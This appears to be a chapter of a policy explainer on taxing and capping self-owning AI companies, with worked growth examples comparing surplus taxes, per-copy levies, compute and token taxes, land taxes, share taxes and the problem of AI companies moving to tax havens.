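A fixed cap on computing would allow more agents every year as software improved. According to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, the same amount of computing could run about 1.77 times as many agents after one year. At that pace, a cap that allowed 1,000 copies today would allow around 17,000 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that had planned to expand.

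The effect would also depend on which companies the cap covered. If it applied only to companies without human owners, it could keep self-owning AIs to a small share of the economy, but human-owned companies would use AI to do the work instead, so wages would fall just as much. If it set the same limit for every company, the largest would have to shrink or break up, but any number of new ones could take their place. This would prevent any one company from becoming too powerful, but it wouldn't limit the total across all companies.

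A limit on all AI compute would slow every part of the scenario, but it would also slow medical research and anything else that uses AI. Countries would have to adopt it together, since one that held back alone would lose business to the others.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss a less drastic option, a separate currency for trade between AI agents. Agents could exchange it for ordinary money, perhaps with human oversight, to pay for compute or for actions in the outside world. By limiting the exchange, a government could restrict how much land or how many chips agents bought while still letting them trade freely with one another. Tomašev and colleagues propose the currency mainly to stop a crash among AI agents from spreading, and they acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless. The scheme would also need strict enforcement, because an agent paid in dollars would have no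 reason to use the separate currency.

A government could also cap the total compute for self-owning AIs, or for all AI companies, and sell permits for it. The companies that could make the most money from compute would buy the permits, and the public would receive the proceeds. Because the permits would put a price on compute, the cap would work much like a levy.

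## Could taxes slow the growth of AI-owned wealth or share it?

A government could cap how much compute AI companies use and auction permits for it, instead of setting a tax and letting the companies choose the amount. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) examine a plan to auction permits for robots and compute and pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend" from the proceeds. They think this amounts to a capital tax plus a basic income, but is harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

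A government could tax AI companies to slow their growth or to share the proceeds with people, but these aims conflict. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah points out in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that a tax meant only to discourage something would ideally raise no money, because the thing it taxed would disappear. A tax meant to share AI wealth, however, depends on the AI companies doing well.

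### What each tax does to the growth rule

In the growth example, each copy cost $10,000 to start and $2,000 a month to run, and earned $3,000 a month, so a company that reinvested its whole surplus grew by 10% a month. The table shows how different taxes would change that growth. The growth rates assume that each copy keeps earning $3,000 a month. In the last column, earnings fall as copies multiply, as in the earlier table of falling prices.

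| Tax | Growth per month | Doubling time | Copies when growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7 months | 14,400 |
| 50% of the surplus | 5% | 14 months | 14,400 |
| $500 a month per copy | 5% | 14 months | 3,300 |
| $1,000 a month per copy | None | Never doubles | 1,000 |
| 4% a year of the company's capital | 9.7% | 7.5 months | 12,900 |

A tax on the surplus slows growth but doesn't stop it, because the company still keeps half the profit. The company eventually runs as many copies as it would have without the tax. By then competition has removed the surplus, so the tax collects nothing. A $500 monthly levy on each copy slows growth by the same amount at first but works like a higher running cost. Growth stops at 3,300 copies, and the levy continues to raise about $1.7 million a month. If AIs did compete until they earned only their upkeep, a per-copy levy would raise more in the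 long run than a profit tax.

The levy's weakness is that it doesn't vary with how much a copy earns. Suppose one copy tutors children and earns $2,600 a month, while another trades shares and earns $10,000. A $1,000 levy turns the tutor's $600 surplus into a $400 loss, so the company shuts it down, even though its work is worth more to customers than it costs to provide. The trader still makes $7,000, enough to fund 70% growth in its number of copies each month.

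The 50% tax would also have to differ from most profit taxes, which let companies deduct what they spend on equipment. Since 2025, American law has let companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once. If an AI company with a surplus of $100,000 spent all of it on new hardware, it would report no profit, pay no tax and keep growing at 10% a month. An ordinary profit tax therefore falls on companies that have stopped growing. To slow an AI company, the government would have to stop it from deducting the cost of new chips immediately.

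### Compute taxes and the older robot tax

A tax on copies has the same problem as a cap on copies, since a company can run fewer, larger ones. A government could tax arithmetic operations (FLOPs) or tokens instead. *Position* says operations may be easier to audit but argues for taxing tokens, because a more efficient model can produce the same text with fewer operations and would be taxed less for the same work.

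Token prices are falling too fast for a fixed charge per token to work for long. Suppose the charge is $1 per million tokens when they sell for $10, a 10% tax. If the price falls ninefold in a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's estimates, the charge becomes 90% of the new price. A percentage tax avoids this problem, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to become less effective for another reason. Once AI can do all essential work, they expect chips and robots to be scarce and software plentiful, with nearly all income going to the owners of the hardware.

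In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose taxing AI services that people buy for their own use and exempting business purchases, as a value-added tax does. They argue that while humans still account for most consumption, a tax on business compute would needlessly discourage useful investment. Their approach suits a government that wants to share the gains, but it would do almost nothing to slow a self-owning AI, which buys compute only for its business.

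The debate about taxing robots raised some of the same issues. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to two worries: that tax systems favoured machines over workers, and that governments would lose revenue as machines replaced them. An American worker's $50,000 salary brings in $7,650 in payroll taxes, while software that does the same job brings in none. In 2017 the European Parliament rejected a robot tax in the same resolution that raised the idea of electronic persons. South Korea's measure that year, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax credit for investment in automation.

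Robot taxes never got much further, partly because nobody could convincingly define a robot. But Korinek and Lockwood still see a use for taxes on machines that replace workers, because such taxes encourage companies to develop technology that makes workers more productive instead. The taxes stop helping in this way once human work has lost most of its value.

### How much of an AI's wealth should people take?

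Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which people own nothing and one AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of its output on its own goals. Each year the government takes a fixed share of what the AI has left and gives it to people. Taking a larger share lets people live better now but slows the growth of the capital, which leaves less to take later.

In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at about 4% a year. It doesn't depend on what the AI wants or how productive it is. This result relies on a particular assumption about how much people value extra consumption. With an assumption that Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, and capital that grows by 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%.

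These rates are designed to give people the most consumption over time, and they wouldn't necessarily stop AIs' wealth from outgrowing people's. In the earlier wealth example, AIs began with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while human wealth grew by 5%. If the government took 4% of the AIs' wealth at the end of each year and people spent it, AIs would catch up after about 50 years instead of 34. The tax would have to be 12.5% to keep humanity's share from falling.

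How people use the money matters as much as the tax rate. If they saved everything they received from the 4% tax and earned 5% on it, their share would eventually settle at 32% instead of falling towards zero.

The model also assumes that a government can tax an AI that owns everything, but in the fifth link governments have lost that power. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, calls it "rather unwise" to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligent AI, and tax laws seem no more likely to survive.

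### Land, energy and other scarce things

Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and owners can't move land abroad. Economists therefore favor taxing rents, meaning income above the minimum someone would accept to supply something. Korinek and Lockwood add that radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique datasets might also earn rents in an AI economy.

In Korinek's model of humans and machines, a land tax could have the same effect as a ban on AI landowners. People died out when machines owned the land and kept the rent. If the government taxed away all the rent and divided it among people, they would have the same income as if they owned the land, even if machines still legally owned it.

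A land tax would raise only small sums today. Trammell and Patel note that it can't take more than the land earns, because then nobody would want to own the land, and natural resources now earn only about 5% of income. The tax would raise the most money once land and energy had become scarce, which is the stage of the scenario that people fear most, but only if the government had set it up beforehand and could still enforce it.

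Energy taxes are easy to collect because the meters already exist. Virginia's legislators have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. If each copy in the growth example used $90 of electricity a month, enough for one H100-equivalent, a tax that doubled the price of electricity would reduce growth only from 10% to 9.1% a month.

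### Owning the companies instead

The public could own part of the companies instead of taking part of their profits each year. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares, which would go into a public fund. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* puts the value of the 50% stake he wants at $7 trillion. That is about $20,000 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get roughly $800 at first, and more if the companies grew.

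A share tax takes no cash out of the company, so it doesn't slow growth. In the growth example, a company that began with 100 copies would have about 30,000 after five years under a share tax, with capital of around $300 million, and the public would own half the company. Under a 50% tax on the surplus, it would have about 1,900 copies and would have paid about $18 million in tax. This comparison overstates the share tax's advantage, since prices would fall long before the company grew that much and the public would have received no cash in the meantime. Still, a government that mainly wants to share AI wealth has good reason to prefer a share tax, while one that fears AI growth has good reason not to.

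Unlike any other tax, a share tax would give a self-owning AI a human owner. Even a small stake would entitle people to part of its assets.

Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, in which each person holds a stake and receives its income. They say people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. This rule, which resembles Korinek's idea of a "human reservation", matters even more if AIs can buy shares. Individual stakes would also avoid giving one government half the votes in every large AI company.

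Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholding because it works as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should be worth a lot. But a one-time tax could frighten investors, who might reasonably expect a second one.

### Who would really pay?

A company may pass a tax on to its customers through higher prices. Under the $500 levy, growth stopped when each copy earned $2,500 a month, compared with $2,000 without it, so customers would pay the whole levy. Some workers would gain. For example, a translator who competes with AI could charge up to 25% more before customers switched.

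Taxes on capital can hurt workers. Albrecht assumes savers need a return of 3 to 5% a year to keep investing. If the government takes half of all returns, an investment has to earn 6 to 10% before tax, so companies stop building anything that earns less. Workers then have less equipment and lower pay. He thinks the features of AI that Trammell and Patel emphasise would make this worse.

He is probably right as long as AI mostly helps people do their jobs. But where copies replace workers, having fewer copies should protect wages. A self-owning AI may also keep investing under a tax that would discourage a human. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, such an AI saves the same share of its output at any tax rate, though this too depends on what they assume about its preferences.

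Lost output is a more serious drawback. Trammell and Patel expect a capital tax to do much more damage after full automation than it does today, because growth would then come mainly from accumulating capital. The 28,000 copies that the taxed company never started might have done useful work, such as designing medicines.

In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein defend AI property rights by appealing to economic growth. They suppose that AIs with rights end up consuming half of everything. If rights make the economy grow faster, it will eventually be more than twice as large as it would have been, and humans will be better off with their half. Governments can address inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them.

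The wait could be long. If rights raised growth from 5% to 6% a year, it would take about 73 years for the economy to be twice as large as it would be without them. If they raised it to 10%, it would take about 15 years. The argument also assumes that the AIs' share stays at half, whereas in the feared scenario it keeps rising. Taxes could keep it at half, but only at rates like the 12.5% in the wealth example, which would reduce the extra growth.

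### Could AI companies leave?

The economist Tyler Cowen asks what would happen if Estonia or El Salvador let AIs work at a tax rate of 5% (Cowen (2023), in *Comment*). Fast growth makes it easier to move capital to a low-tax country, because a company can put new investment there instead of shipping its old machines. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but within a year if it earns 100%.

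The global minimum corporate tax shows how governments can respond. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million should pay 15% wherever they operate. If a subsidiary pays less, the parent company's home country can collect the difference. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group does business can. A tax haven therefore gains little by charging less. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% in 2025.

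But the United States never adopted these rules, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from most of them. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the rules are weakest for the companies an AI tax would most need to reach. The threshold for the rules also applies to groups of companies, so a thousand ownerless AI companies with no common parent might each fall below it, even if copies of the same model ran them all. The rules also exempt some of the profit from buildings and equipment, which helps companies that own data centres.

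Avi-Yonah would avoid the problem by taxing AI where its users are. He argues that servers and programmers can move, but millions of customers mostly stay where they are. A country could adopt such a tax alone, at least for sales to people and ordinary businesses. The tax would miss trade among AI companies that had all moved abroad, which makes up most of the economy in the later stages of the scenario.

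### A government that lives on AI taxes

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. If AI companies replaced workers, much of that revenue would have to come from taxing the companies instead. The government would then have less reason to listen to its citizens, as happens in states funded by oil. It would also have a reason to protect AI companies from anything that slowed their growth, including its own taxes on them.

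Even if no one abolishes the dividend, it could shrink as a share of capital income. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. If it starts at half of all capital income and grows by 5% a year while capital income grows by 15%, it will be only about 8% of capital income after twenty years. Many people might not complain, because their payments would have more than doubled.

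The usual inequality statistics might not reveal the problem either. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among humans could fall while AIs took nearly all the growth, because fewer humans would be getting rich from AI. A government that judged its policy by the gap between rich and poor people would wrongly conclude that the policy was working.

Personal stakes in AI companies are safer than payments from the budget, because a government would have to confiscate the stakes openly. But owners still depend on courts and police to enforce their claims.

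### Does an AI have to be a person to pay tax?

Several of these taxes work whether or not AIs are legal persons. A cloud provider can add a compute levy to each customer's bill, an electricity company can do the same with an energy tax, and a government can seize land if nobody pays the tax on it. Human-owned AI companies already pay corporate tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes tracking how much of a company's output comes from its software and robots. The company that benefits would pay the tax, so the machines wouldn't need personhood.

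Taxes on an AI's own income or wealth are harder to collect without a legal person to bill. Avi-Yonah favours personhood for this reason. He wants to tax a particular AI according to the harm it does, without taxing its developer's other activities. He would make developers fully liable for any AI that wasn't in its own company, and he is sure this would lead them to set up such companies. But those companies are already legal persons, so his plan may not need a new kind of personhood. The plan would also encourage developers to split their AIs among separate companies, which weakens capital requirements.

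Cowen worries about AIs that have no owner and pay no tax. People could pay for an AI, give up ownership and use its services tax-free. At the American corporate rate of 21%, and without immediate deductions, a taxed company in the growth example would grow by 7.9% a month. An untaxed AI growing by 10% a month would double its size relative to the company every three years.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes assigning owners to such AIs instead of making them persons. An AI running on a private server would belong to the server's owner. If it ran in the cloud and nobody could trace its owner, it would belong to the first person to decrypt it and take control, and the government could offer a bounty if the AI wasn't valuable enough to justify the effort. This would turn a self-owning AI back into property that somebody pays tax on. It might also encourage people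 to break into AIs whose owners were merely hard to find.

Personhood would make a cooperative AI easier to tax, because the AI would have a name, accounts and assets that officials could seize. It would also let the AI claim deductions and fight its tax bill in court. An AI that keeps its money in cryptocurrency under a secret key could ignore an income tax whatever its legal status, but it would still pay a compute levy whenever it rented a server from a company that charged the levy.
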